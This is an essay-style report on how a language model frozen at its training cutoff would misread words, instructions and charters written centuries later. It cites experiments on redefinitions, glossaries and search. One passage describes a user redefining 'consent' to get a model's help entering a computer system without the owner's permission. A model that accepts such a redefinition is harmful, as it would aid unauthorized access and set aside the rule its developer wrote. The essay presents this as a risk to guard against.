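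GPT-5.1 was right 96.5 percent of the time when it had to pick which of four sentences used a word in a new sense. But the prompt stated that exactly one sentence did, so a model can find it by noticing, for example, that three sentences are about fish and one is about dating, without working out what the new sense means. Gemma 3, a small Google model with 4 billion weights, could define only 19.3 percent of the words but picked the right sentence for 91.0 percent. In ordinary writing, people rarely say that they are using a word in a new sense, and they don't provide three old uses for comparison.

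Zhao and colleagues also did not separate the words by each model's training cutoff. They collected words up to January 2026, and many were probably in the models' training text, so the 54.9 percent does not measure how well a model handles senses that are new to it.

Their results do show that several examples work better than one. Three leading models had all failed to define 1,058 of the neologisms, 185 of them old words with new senses. With one example sentence, the models defined 37 to 50 percent of these, and with three, they defined 53 to 67 percent. A language model had written the examples from the definitions, so they may have been more helpful than sentences from ordinary text.

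The best evidence that familiar words are harder comes from an experiment without such hints. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, invented special vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some of the terms were common words with a new meaning, some were invented words, and some were common words with their usual meaning. Two models then answered multiple-choice questions about passages that used the terms but did not define them. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers:

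| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Invented word | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Common word, usual meaning | 14.8 | 4.2 |

Both models made more mistakes with redefined common words than with words they could never have seen before.

Wu and Xiao then checked whether DeepSeek V4 Flash was less confident when it was wrong. On their score, 1 means that confidence separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The model scored 0.72 for invented words but only 0.46 for redefined ones. Taking the most common of ten further answers still left 65 percent of the original errors on redefined words.

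These meanings were local to an imaginary workplace, and a language model wrote the questions to depend on them, so the error rates can't be applied to ordinary text from a later century. But a frozen model would face the same difficulty with new senses that familiar words gain after its training.

### Will a model accept a new definition?

Some early results suggested that larger models might be worse at using new definitions. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task in which the prompt redefines π as 462 and the model must choose 3 or 4 as its first digit. The smallest models in every family did better than chance, but in more than half of the families, the largest performed at or below chance. The person who proposed the task suspected that larger models stick more strongly to the usual meaning.

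*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found the same problem in programming. When a program swapped the names of two built-in functions, large models still preferred the usual code, which was now wrong. A 2025 follow-up on redefinition, which Wu and Xiao cite, has "Pitfalls of scale" in its title, which suggests the problem persisted.

The best models of 2026 have largely overcome this problem. Wu and Xiao tested models on 1,244 questions from the 2023 task. GPT-6 Astra followed the new definition in 99.8 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0 percent, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in only 63.0 percent. Without the redefinition, both OpenAI models used the usual meaning about 98 percent of the time, so the redefinition was what changed their answers.

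In real text, a definition comes with other sentences that may not fit it. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small Chinese model from 2024. They told it, for example, to interpret "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. Over 870 pairs of words, the redefinition raised the average probability of the newly correct word from 0 to 59 percent. They then added one more sentence between the definition and the test:

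| Added sentence (simplified) | Effect on the redefinition |
|---|---|
| "The letter eats crumbs" | Almost none |
| "She posted the letter" | Weakens it |
| "The mouse eats crumbs" | Reverses it |
| "She posted the mouse" | Reverses it |

When given no definition, the model learned almost nothing from a sentence like "the letter eats crumbs" and still treated "mouse" as the natural word for the animal.

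Newer models may stick to a definition more consistently, but the third row is still a concern for any glossary because old and new usage can coexist for centuries. A glossary might correctly give the current word for something while the document below it still uses the old word.

Kim and colleagues found another sign that models are harder to correct on familiar words. They asked models how Korean words had been formed, for example by joining two words or shortening a phrase. Supplying the definition raised proprietary models' accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for words from after the cutoff, but by only 3.3 points for words from before it.

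### Does the model know what year it is?

The date of a text is also a clue to its meaning. A date after the model's training cutoff can make the model more likely to consider a new sense of a word, though the date can't supply that sense.

Suppose the sentence "the cloud was down, so nobody could work" is 50 times as likely under the new sense of "cloud" as under the old one. If the model starts from odds of 1 to 999 for the new sense, the sentence raises its probability to about 5 percent. If the model has information that fifty years have passed and starts from odds of 1 to 19, the sentence raises the probability to 72 percent.

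To make this adjustment, a model needs both the current date and its own cutoff date. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) showed that models can give the wrong cutoff. They asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for where the answers suddenly got worse. For xAI's Grok-4, this happened with events from late 2024, which matches the cutoff that xAI gives. Asked directly for its cutoff, however, the model answered November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, although its answers got worse only for events from September 2023 and OpenAI puts the cutoff at July 2024.

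Some models have no single clear knowledge cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse for material from February 2023 and again for material from December 2024, perhaps because its developers trained it in stages.

An error of two or three years would hardly matter for a model in use a century later. Not knowing the current date would matter much more, because the model would probably assume that little time had passed since its training. Users can prevent this by putting the current date in the prompt. They can also include the date of each document, since people in 2300 may ask about a contract from 2190. But stating a date may not be enough. In the experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, models could repeat the year they were told while their verb tenses hardly changed. Neither that study nor the one by Pęzik and colleagues tested whether a stated date changes which sense of a word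 a model chooses.

### A glossary in the prompt

The simplest fix is to give the model definitions of the words that have changed. On 761 of Wu and Xiao's questions about invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 69.9 percent correctly without a definition and 96.6 percent with the original definition. With a definition that another model had written from the source, it answered 94.9 percent correctly.

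Wu and Xiao also had DeepSeek V4 Flash define the terms from its own knowledge. Its definitions corrected 86 answers but turned 79 correct ones wrong, so accuracy rose only to 70.8 percent. A frozen model therefore can't write its own glossary from memory, and the definitions have to come from people who know the later meanings or texts that contain them.

Real documents are harder. One distribution agreement in the study defines "Trademarks" as the names on an attached list, and a later clause requires the distributor to report any unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Without the definition, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly concluded that the distributor must also report misuse of a similar name not on the list. On 1,500 questions about commercial contracts, adding the contract's definition raised accuracy only from 78.7 to 84.0 percent. It corrected 163 of the 320 errors but introduced 83 new ones.

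Some of those questions were faulty, and others depended on parts of the contract that the model had not seen. On a separate set of 671 questions focused more closely on the definitions, accuracy rose from 77.2 to 98.2 percent. A definition seems to work very well when it supplies all the information the reader lacks, and much less well when the answer also depends on other information.

If 20,000 words had gained new senses and each entry took 30 tokens, a glossary of them would take 600,000 tokens and fit into a single prompt for GPT-6 Astra. But the models in these experiments received only the definition they needed, so the results don't show that a model would apply the right entry out of 20,000. A program could instead add entries only for the words in each request.

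Deciding which words need an entry may be harder. Wu and Xiao point out that people leave out what they expect their readers to know already. Someone in 2326 would not think to explain an ordinary word to a reader from 2026. The automatic methods for detecting semantic change could suggest candidates, but they produce many false alarms and would miss some changes.

### Can the old model read the glossary?

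But people in 2326 would write the glossary in the English of 2326. Wu and Xiao tested only definitions written in English that the models had already learned, so their results are optimistic for a glossary written centuries later.

Based on rates of lexical replacement, a basic word has on average a 94 percent chance of surviving 300 years. A rough estimate of the chance that all ten main words in a definition survive that long is therefore 0.94^10, or about 54 percent. If all ten were as stable as "two" and "who", the chance would be at least 81 percent, but too few words are that stable to define much with them.

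A definition can still be useful if the reader doesn't know one of its words. A word whose sense has changed is a bigger risk, particularly because related words can change in similar ways. Someone explaining the modern sense of "awful" to a model frozen in 1750 would naturally use the synonym "terrible". But "terrible" still commonly meant "causing terror" then, so the definition would seem to confirm the old sense of "awful". Defining it as "very bad" would work in both centuries.

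Writers can avoid an endless series of glossaries, each explaining the last, by starting with entries that use only words whose meanings have not changed and using those to explain the rest. They can add example sentences to give the model a second source of evidence in case it misreads the definition. They can also test each entry by asking the model questions whose answers depend on the new sense, and rewrite the entry until the answers are right. Scholars who have studied the old language could write the entries in it, as classicists today can write in Latin, and newer models might do the same.

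So the objection rules out a glossary that people write without considering the old model, but not one they write for it and test on it. The objection is strongest when a whole group of related words has changed together, because few stable words are then left to explain them.

### Searching recent text

A model that can search may not need a prepared glossary. Kim and colleagues gave three models web search and asked them to define words from after their cutoffs. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct definitions, based on 46 to 55 words per model:

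| Model | Word alone | One example | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 | 42 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 42 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15 | 17 | 52 |

Searching worked much better than one example, probably because a search can find many uses of a word and sometimes an explanation of it. But of the 46 words newer than all three models, there were nine that none of the models could define exactly even after searching. At least one model had defined two of those nine exactly from a single example sentence.

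In this test, however, the question named the word that the model had to look up. In ordinary reading, the model has to recognize without being told that a word needs looking up, and it tends not to do so when the word is familiar. Automatic retrieval does not solve this. When Wu and Xiao had a program select passages from contracts to go with each question, the selection included the relevant definition in only 29 to 44 percent of cases. The program chose passages that resembled the question, and a definition elsewhere in the document may not resemble it.

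A system could look up every important word in a current dictionary instead of relying on the model to notice which words may have changed meaning, but the model would then have much more text to read. The glossary problem is also harder with search results. Today's web pages explain a few new words in language that the models otherwise know, but pages from 2326 would use later language throughout, and nobody would have written them for an old model.

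### Adding a word to the model

It is also possible to add a word to a model without altering any of its existing weights. This is much less work than continued training of the whole model, although strictly speaking the result is no longer the same frozen model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, do it in three steps:

1. They add a new token to the vocabulary and give it the embedding of an unrelated existing word, such as "accurate".
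2. They collect questions that end with a request for a certain kind of answer, with the new token naming the kind. Each question comes with one answer that fits the intended meaning and one that does not.
3. They adjust only the new embedding, until the fitting answers become more probable.

They taught Gemma 3 seven such words, for answers that were short, flattering, wrong and so on, using 2,100 examples for each. To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the example answers each word closed:

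share of gap closed = (score with the new word − normal score) ÷ (score of the examples − normal score)

The average was 92 percent. Ten examples in the prompt worked far less well for this small model, but quite well for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Written instructions may work just as well as trained new words. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two new words for Mistral 7B, a small model. The word for short answers closed 95.5 percent of the gap, and a written instruction closed 94.8 percent. For answers suitable for children, the new word closed 69.2 percent and the instruction 85.7 percent.

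When Park and colleagues used both new words in one request, the share of child-friendly answers fell to 23.4 percent. Hewitt and colleagues combined new words more successfully, especially after training on more varied requests. Combinations matter for a frozen model because a sentence from 2326 might contain several words that need new embeddings.

It can also be hard to check what a new embedding means to the model. Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma for synonyms of the word they had trained to produce one-sentence answers, and one of the results was "lack", which makes no sense to people. But when they prompted Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. An embedding could therefore pass tests while carrying associations that no one intended.

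Both studies taught styles of answering, which differs from teaching a new sense of an old word. To teach a model from 1976 the computing sense of "cloud", developers would need many examples of correct responses to it. They would also need a separate token for that sense, so that the model could still understand "cloud" in text about the weather. Someone would then have to choose the right token each time the word occurred. Any person or program able to make that choice already understands the later language and could give the model a definition instead.

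## How would a frozen model misread instructions, norms and value words centuries later?

Nobody can yet test a language model on instructions written centuries after its training cutoff, so any answer must be inferred from how models behave over shorter periods and from the mistakes people make with old books. People misread Shakespeare when they give his words their modern senses. A frozen model would make the reverse mistake, reading a later century's words in the senses they had in its training text.

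### Four kinds of misreading

If a hospital in 2326 used a model frozen in 2026 as an assistant, and its managers wrote instructions in the English of their own time, the model could misread those instructions in four ways.

Some instructions will contain words coined after 2026. The model has no stored meaning for such a word, so the problem is visible, and the model can search for the word or prompt the user for its meaning. The rest of the sentence often supplies part of the meaning. In Shakespeare's *Twelfth Night*, a character offers to play for his freedom at "tray-trip". The linguist David Crystal points out in *To modernize or not to modernize* that "play" is enough to show that tray-trip is some kind of game.

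A reader can miss that a familiar word has a new main sense. The literary scholar C. S. Lewis (1960), in *Studies in Words*, observed that readers first try the sense most common in their own time. If the result is nonsense, they try another, but if it makes tolerable sense, they read on. Lewis called the sense that misleads them the "dangerous sense". For a frozen model, the dangerous senses would be those most common in its training text, as when Talkie took "computers" to be people.

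A word can also keep its sense while people apply it to new cases. Suppose the hospital has a rule against buying food produced with cruelty to animals. "Cruelty" may still mean causing needless suffering in 2326, but by then most people might count ordinary fish farming as cruel. The model could define the word correctly and still order farmed fish. Concept creep, the widening of words for harm, could cause such mistakes, and so could the reverse, if people stopped calling some practice cruel.

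Finally, the force of a phrase can change. When a senior doctor today writes "you may want to check the dose", a junior doctor understands it as an order. If a phrase that was a real suggestion in 2026 has become the normal way to give orders by 2326, the model will treat those orders as optional. Phrases can also weaken. Lewis complained that people had begun to use "unthinkable" for things that were merely undesirable. A model trained only on the stronger use would treat "it would be unthinkable to discharge her today" as an absolute ban, although the writer might have accepted a good reason to discharge her.

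Value words may be especially likely to lose precision. Lewis thought that most people care more about expressing approval and disapproval than about describing things, so descriptive words turn into judgments, and some end up meaning only "good" or "bad". "Rotten" had become so general that people had to say "bad" when they meant that food was rotten. If "cruel" changed in the same way, a request to delete the cruel comments from a patients' forum might cover spam and dull jokes, while a frozen model would delete only comments that could hurt someone. Lewis relied on wide reading and gave no counts, so his examples show that such changes happen but not how often.

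Unnoticed misreadings may be a bigger problem after two centuries than after ten centuries. Lewis, who taught medieval literature, found that readers of very old texts know what they do not understand. With more recent books, they may discover after years of contented reading that they have been giving words senses the author never intended. Similarly, a model frozen in 2026 might fail so obviously on the English of 3026 that nobody would rely on it, but on the English of 2226 it might seem fluent while misreading the occasional word.

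### A modern instruction with the senses of 1755

No one knows which words will change meaning by 2326, so this example uses a hypothetical model frozen in 1755, the year Samuel Johnson published his dictionary. A hospital today might ask the model to draft a letter about an incurable illness, with the instruction "Be candid with the patient and avoid condescension."

The hospital wants a letter that tells the truth plainly and treats the patient as an equal. One sense of *candid* in the American Heritage Dictionary is not leaving out anything unpleasant. Merriam-Webster's first sense of *condescension* is a patronizing attitude or behaviour.

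The 1756 abridged edition of *Samuel Johnson's Dictionary of the English Language* defines "candid" as either "white" or "fair; open; ingenuous", where "ingenuous" means free from deceit. A reader who took the word to mean "open" would do fairly well, but writers of the time also called people candid if they were free from malice and slow to find fault. When Alexander Pope wrote "Laugh where we must, be candid where we can" in 1732, he was recommending kindness, not frankness. Johnson's definition of "candour" begins with "sweetness of temper", and an 1802 dictionary entry reproduced by Bible Portal defines it as a disposition to judge other people's opinions and actions fairly, without envy or malice. In this sense, a doctor who is candid with patients thinks well of them, perhaps by not blaming their illness on drink, but need not give them bad news.

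The other half of the instruction, "avoid condescension", invites a worse misreading. For Johnson, to condescend was to give up the privileges of superior rank voluntarily and meet inferiors on equal terms. Many people considered this a virtue. In a theological dictionary of 1802, Buck called condescension a kind of benevolence that helps a person of lower rank feel less constrained, and considered it a Christian duty. In the best-known literary example, which Grammarphobia's *Lady Catherine's condescension* (2010) discusses, the clergyman Mr Collins in Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* uses the word to praise his aristocratic patron. A reader who understood the word this way would take the instruction to mean "do not step down to the patient's level".

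The model frozen in 1755 might therefore write a letter that judges the patient kindly, is vague about the illness and treats the patient as the doctor's inferior, which people now call condescension. The letter would fit the 1755 meaning of the instruction, but it would be the kind of letter the hospital had tried to rule out.

The modern sense was rare in 1755, but it existed. Grammarphobia notes that Johnson had written three years earlier of an old friend who received him "with all the insolence of condescension". The model's training text would have contained a few such uses, but no sign that this sense would become the main one.

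Two more words from Johnson's dictionary show that the risk of misreading varies. He defines "complacent" as "civil; affable; soft". If a hospital today wrote that its safety inspectors must never be complacent, a reader who knew only that sense would conclude that they must never be polite. The first sense he gives for "careful" is "anxious", so a note that a patient should be careful about salt could be read as advice to worry about it. This mistake is less likely because Johnson also lists "cautious", and a reader who knows both senses can choose the one that fits.

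### How often would an instruction contain a misread word?

One misread word was enough to reverse half of the hospital's instruction. Suppose a model misreads each content word with probability p. Content words are those that carry most of the meaning, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as opposed to words like "the" and "of". If the mistakes are independent of each other and an instruction has n different content words, then:

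chance of at least one misreading = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 2 percent and 20 content words, the chance is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33 percent.

The 2 percent is an illustration, because nobody has measured p for any model over centuries. It would result, for example, if a tenth of words gained a new sense and a fifth of those words' uses had that sense (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). A fifth is roughly the share found for the Swedish word "ledning".

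Shakespeare's English offers a rough comparison over about 400 years. Crystal and his son Ben compiled a dictionary of every word in the plays and poems that differs at all from modern usage. They found just over 3,000 out of about 20,000. Many of these, such as "morn" and "vasty", cause almost no trouble. Crystal expected at most 1,000, or one in 20 of all the words, to be difficult, either because they are opaque, like "incarnadine", or because they are deceptive, like "ecstasy" in the sense of madness.

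A value of 2 percent for unnoticed misreadings is compatible with that count but does not follow from it. The 5 percent includes opaque words, which a reader would notice. It also counts each word once, however often Shakespeare used it, so it does not measure the share of difficult words on a page. Crystal adds that English changed rapidly in the two centuries between Chaucer and Shakespeare and has changed slowly since. Another period of rapid change after 2026 could make p much higher.

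The table shows how the result depends on p and on the length of the instruction:

| Chance of misreading each word | 5 content words | 20 content words | 100 content words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 39% |

Context lowers p, the chance that the model misreads a given word. If the surrounding words led the model to correct three out of four mistakes, p would fall from 2 to 0.5 percent, and the chance of misreading at least one of 20 words would fall from 33 to about 10 percent.

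How much context helps depends on the word. Crystal's *Remember thy friends* compares two of Shakespeare's words. "Humorous" could mean "moody". When a courtier in *As You Like It* warns that the Duke has turned against Orlando and adds that "the Duke is humorous", readers are unlikely to think the Duke is funny. "Revolting" meant "rebelling", and the sense "disgusting" appeared only around 1800. Shakespeare used the word four times, in phrases such as "revolting land", and the modern sense fits all four, so context would not have corrected the misreading.

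The formula also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly. Words from one subject often change together, so some instructions would contain several misread words and many would contain none. If 2 percent of words are misread and each instruction has 20 words, the average is 0.4 misread words per instruction. If misread words always came in groups of four, only 10 percent of instructions would contain any.

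Many misread words would make no difference to what the model does. A model that took "revolting" to mean "disgusting" rather than "rebelling" could still send troops to the right place. But a model that misreads a common word will probably do so repeatedly, which multiplies the harm, though it also makes the mistake easier for users to discover.

### When the old text is a charter

In the cases so far, the model's old word senses caused errors because the people giving instructions were alive and meant something else. Those senses can help when the model interprets a founding charter. Suppose a charity writes its charter in 2026 and keeps a model frozen in that year to interpret it. By 2326, the wording and the model's weights are unchanged, but the trustees read the charter in the senses of their own time, so their interpretation differs from the model's. If the question is what the founders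 meant, the model's interpretation is more likely to be right.

The United States Constitution promises to protect the states against "domestic Violence", which meant riots and uprisings when the clause was written. Most Americans now use those words for abuse in the home. Lawyers know the older sense, so the change does little harm, but a reader who knew only the modern sense would think the clause was about families.

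Disputes are harder to settle when a word keeps its meaning but people change what they apply it to. In 1791 the states ratified an amendment that bans "cruel and unusual punishments". "Cruel" still means much the same thing, but Congress had made whipping a punishment for theft in 1790, and most Americans today would call whipping cruel. A model frozen in 1791 would probably treat it as allowed. Whether that is correct depends on whether the amendment bans only the punishments that people in 1791 considered cruel, or all cruel punishments, including those that people then failed to recognize as cruel. A perfect record of the language of 1791 could not settle this, because "cruel" has the same sense in both readings.

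Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI could preserve detailed values and goals for an extremely long time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. On this view, a preserved AI system that understood the aims behind a charter could settle what the charter meant, even for cases that its writers never discussed and that the text alone can't resolve.

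Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how such an institution might work. The founders would align an AGI with a constitution, so that it understood the text and had the goal of enforcing it, and would give it the power to do so. They would store copies of its weights in several places. Other AGIs might enforce the constitution from day to day and keep learning, and people could reload the original AGI to check that their goals had not changed. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, asking them what the US Constitution means and treating their answers as final.

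Judges today have to reconstruct the usage of 1787 from surviving texts. An exact copy of the model would avoid this problem because it would still have the usage of its own time, so the charter would be clear to it. But people would question it in the language of their own time. Someone asking in 2326 whether a new practice violates the charter would have to describe the practice, and the model might misread the description. It might also misread amendments, which later generations would write in later English.

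The systems that had gone on learning could translate for the frozen model, but the frozen model is supposed to check those same systems. If their concept of "harm" had shifted, their translations could contain the shift, and the frozen model might approve conduct that it would have condemned given an accurate description. An independent translator would reduce this risk.

The comparison with ghosts raises another difficulty, because the founders disagreed about what their own text meant. In 1791 Madison argued that the Constitution gave Congress no power to create a national bank, and Hamilton argued that it did. Founders who disagreed in this way would have to choose one interpretation before training the model, or training might settle the question without anyone noticing.

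If a frozen model were the final interpreter of a charter, people could also no longer change the charter in a common way, by keeping its words and gradually reading them differently over generations. They would have to amend the text openly. That would protect a good rule from being slowly weakened, but it would also make any moral blind spot the founders had harder to correct.

### Whose meaning should count?

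The hospital and the charity need different things from the same model, so someone has to decide which meaning it should follow. One possible rule is that words keep the meaning they had in the model's training period. Some lawyers defend a similar rule, originalism, for constitutions. The rule works best for a charter from that period, especially when people have a motive to reinterpret it. For example, it would prevent trustees from stretching the word "charitable" to spend the charity's money on themselves. It fails for every living person whose usage has changed, as with the patient, whose haughty letter would count as correct.

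A second rule gives words the meaning that the speaker intends. This suits everyday requests, which serve only to tell the model what someone wants. Lewis notes that what a speaker means can differ from what a word means even when nobody makes a mistake. For example, someone who suggests supper after the theatre has a biscuit and cocoa in mind, while a friend expects a proper meal. A good assistant tries to find out which one the speaker means. If "speaker" includes whoever wrote a document, the rule also covers old texts. The charter then has the meaning its founders intended, and a contract from 2190 has the meaning its signers intended, even if someone shows it to the model in 2300.

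This rule fails when the model cannot tell what the speaker means, and users can abuse it. Suppose a developer in 2026 forbids its model to help anyone enter a computer system without the owner's consent. In 2326, a user tells the model that "consent" now includes any case in which the owner has not objected. The claim might be true, since words do change in such ways, and a frozen model could not check it from memory. But the developer wrote the ban, so the developer's sense of "consent" should decide what it covers, and the user's sense should apply only to the user's own sentences.

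Under a third rule, the model follows the purpose behind the words. This can preserve the intent of an instruction that the other rules would misread. A model frozen in 1755 that asked what a modern hospital wants for its patients might realize that the hospital would not want to send them a cold, superior letter. Purpose also helps with new cases. If the hospital banned cruelly produced food in order to prevent suffering, the model would ask whether farmed fish suffer, regardless of what people in 2026 thought of fish farming.

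But the model has to infer the purpose, and it may use old norms to do so. A model frozen in 1755 might infer that a doctor's letter should keep the patient calm and respectful, and its misreadings of "candid" and "condescension" would both seem to fit that purpose. Following purpose also gives the model a lot of discretion. If a charter limits trustees to ten years and the model infers that the purpose is good management, it might let an excellent trustee stay for twenty. The founders may have chosen a fixed number to rule out that argument.

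The speaker's meaning at the time of writing fits a wider range of texts than either the training period's senses or the text's purpose. The training period's senses are therefore a sensible starting point only for documents from that period. Purpose is most useful as a check. If carrying out an instruction would defeat its likely purpose, the model has a reason to ask before it acts.

### Would a capable model work it out?

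An optimist could reply that if a strong model frozen in 2026 knew the year was 2326, it could expect many words to have changed and look for signs of it. Unlike Shakespeare's readers, it could also ask the writer what a word means, and the best current models reliably follow a new definition once they have one.

Lewis gives a reason to doubt that intelligence is enough. In an exam, a schoolboy had to explain a passage from *Julius Caesar* that asks whether it is "physical" to walk about in the damp morning air. He took "physical" to mean "sane", as the opposite of "mental" in the sense of "mad". His reading makes excellent sense, but that sense of "mental" arose long after Shakespeare. Lewis admired the boy's cleverness and thought scholars would probably accept his answer if the history of the word were lost. A clever reader can usually invent a meaning for an odd phrase that would leave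 a dull reader stuck.

A model frozen in 1755, when condescension was considered a virtue, might wonder why a hospital would tell doctors to "avoid condescension". But the word could also mean deference to other people's wishes. In *Tom Jones* (1749), Henry Fielding wrote of people's "extreme servility and condescension to their superiors". The model might therefore conclude that the hospital was warning doctors against giving in to their patients, which would be reasonable advice but is still the wrong reading.

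The optimistic reply works best for unknown words. A capable model will usually notice them, and can then search or ask.

A strong model should notice that a familiar word has a new sense when the old sense clearly does not fit, as with the humorous Duke, but may miss the change when the old sense does fit, as with the revolting land. Wu and Xiao found that even GPT-6 Astra makes more mistakes with redefined common words than with invented ones. Lewis's remedy was to note a suspicious word and watch for it in other texts, which often explain it. A model with access to plenty of recent writing could do the same, and a glossary could supply some of the new senses, but the model would still need a reason to check the right word.

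Changes of force are easier to discover once the model has acted. If it treats an order as a suggestion, the manager will probably complain, and the model can interpret the phrase correctly for the rest of the conversation. The surrounding words may also help. Crystal points out that people who cannot define "finical" still know that "finical rogue" is an insult. But a complaint comes too late if the first mistake does serious damage, and there may be none if the instruction comes from a document whose author is absent.

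The reply is weakest where a word keeps its sense but covers new cases. A model could predict that people in 2326 will disagree with people in 2026 about what is cruel, but it could not infer from general knowledge of moral change whether they object to fish farming, or no longer object to something that troubled people in 2026. It would need their judgments of particular cases. Even then, it would have to decide whether a rule written in 2026 should follow the new judgments or the old ones, and understanding the language better would not settle that.

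## Could people keep their language readable to an old model?

Hospital managers in 2326 who use a model frozen in 2026 could learn to write the English of 2026, agree on rules for reading each document, or put a translator between themselves and the model. People have used all three methods with old texts, but never to help a reader from an earlier time understand new ones.

### Languages that schools held still

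Classical Latin took shape in less than a century, in the time of Cicero and Virgil. *Not Dead Yet* (Grafton, 2015) reviews a history of the language by the German classicist Jürgen Leonhardt, who argues that these writers became such powerful examples that the basic grammar stopped changing. About 1,700 years later, Isaac Newton published his *Principia* in correct Latin so that scholars across Europe could read it.

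This continuity depended on schools. Leonhardt guesses that in about 400, the Mediterranean world had up to 100,000 people with a good Latin education. In the seventh century it had just a few hundred, and most writers mixed up the case endings. *Latein* (2010), another review of the book, credits Charlemagne's reform of education with keeping Latin an international language for the next thousand years. So a fixed language can nearly disappear within three centuries, and people can restore it if books and a few teachers survive.

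Leonhardt considers Sanskrit the closest parallel to Latin. Students of Sanskrit memorized the nearly 4,000 short rules of a grammar that Panini composed more than 2,000 years ago. Later scholars wrote commentaries on it. In the Islamic world, scholars read the Quran in a uniform Classical Arabic and explained its difficult words in commentaries. Today's written Arabic still has largely the same grammar as Classical Arabic.

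None of this stopped ordinary speech from changing. Spoken Latin turned into French, Spanish and Italian, and spoken Arabic split into dialects that dropped the old case endings. The schools preserved what was in effect a second language, which a minority spent years learning. Newton thought in English and translated his work into Latin clause by clause. In the Renaissance, scholars demanded stricter classical Latin just as everyday languages were becoming important for writing, and schools could not teach both well. By 1800 Latin was no longer a language of communication.

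The vocabulary also kept growing. Medieval philosophers such as Abelard and Aquinas added new words and expressions to a basically classical grammar. Arabic speakers often reused old words, and official academies still create Arabic terms for new technology. "Sayyara", which means a company of travellers in the Quran, now means a car. A model trained only on Classical Arabic could parse a report that a sayyara had hit a wall, but would interpret the word as a caravan. Some Renaissance purists refused to use any word that Cicero had not used, and Erasmus mocked them in 1528 for calling the Christian God "Jupiter". Their policy would be the worst one for a frozen model because it forces new meanings into old words, and it would be much safer to use an obviously new word and explain it.

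Students of 2026 English would have an advantage over students of Latin, because the frozen model could correct their exercises. It would catch words that did not exist in 2026. But it might accept a familiar word used with its 2326 meaning if the sentence also made sense with the 2026 meaning.

### Do print and schooling slow a language down?

Keeping English readable to an old model would take less work if everyday English barely changed on its own, as it might now that most people go to school and can consult a dictionary. hellog (2018), a Japanese blog on the history of English, quotes a textbook by Albert Baugh and Thomas Cable. They argue that printing, popular education and better communications help new words spread, so vocabulary grows faster. The same forces promote a standard, which slows changes in grammar. That standard took time to develop. *English Language Change and the Advent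 of Printing*, a University of Toronto course page, argues that the press took several centuries to have its full effect, and that government clerks had arguably begun to standardize English before printing reached England.

This combination doesn't help a frozen model much, because the model has more trouble with new words and senses than with changes of style. Dictionaries don't prevent new senses, because their editors add a sense once enough people use it. English has changed fairly slowly since Shakespeare, which fits the idea that standards slow language change, but many other things changed over the same centuries. Even in a country full of schools and dictionaries, a phrase can change its main sense within a generation, as "domestic violence" did in the United States.

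### How courts recover old meanings

The US Constitution promises to protect the states against "domestic Violence", meaning riots and uprisings. Lee and Phillips (2019), in *Data-Driven Originalism*, read each use of the phrase in context in two large collections of American texts and recorded its sense. From 1760 to 1979, about 98 percent of the uses referred to uprisings. From 1980 to 2009, about 96 percent referred to abuse in the family. The neighbouring words changed as well, from "invasion", "suppress" and "legislature" to "women", "victims" and "shelter". Lee and Phillips found no clear example of the family sense before the 1980s, so a model trained on these texts up to 1975 could not have learned it.

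Most lawyers agree that the old sense governs the clause. Solum (2015), in *The Fixation Thesis*, argues that the meaning of a text is fixed when it is written. He points out that nobody would try to understand a thirteenth-century letter as if its author were writing today. *Textualism and linguistic drift* (2024), a post on a legal blog, adds that readers hardly need old dictionaries here, because the clause protects states, and it is hard to see how anyone could protect a state against abuse in a home.

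Stein (2009), in *The Domestic Violence Clause in 'New Originalist' Theory*, disputes how much this example proves. Perhaps the phrase meant "violence within a state", and riots were only the cases its drafters had in mind. At the Constitutional Convention, the southern states proposed replacing "domestic violence" with "insurrections", and lost six votes to five. If the broader reading is right, the words always covered family abuse, although nobody in 1787 expected the clause to apply to it. Solum replied that it is unclear how a state could be protected against one spouse's violence towards another. Stein answered that riots can also consist of private violence.

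Stein admits he doesn't know whether the phrase meant riots or whether riots were only the cases people expected it to cover. He suspects that if any policy depended on the answer, his own would follow his policy preferences. He would rather judges followed earlier rulings, which prevents sudden changes but allows gradual ones. Originalists tend to give earlier rulings less weight when they conflict with the original meaning.

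Counting old uses has not settled more heated disputes. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the "right of the people to keep and bear Arms" belongs to individuals, not only to militia members. Phillips and Blackman (2021), in *Corpus Linguistics and Heller*, searched about 140 million words from 1760 to 1799 for "bear" near "arms" and sampled 100 uses. Of the two people who separately classified the sample, one judged 89 percent to be about collective or military use and the other 93 percent. They judged only 3 to 5 percent to be about individual use.

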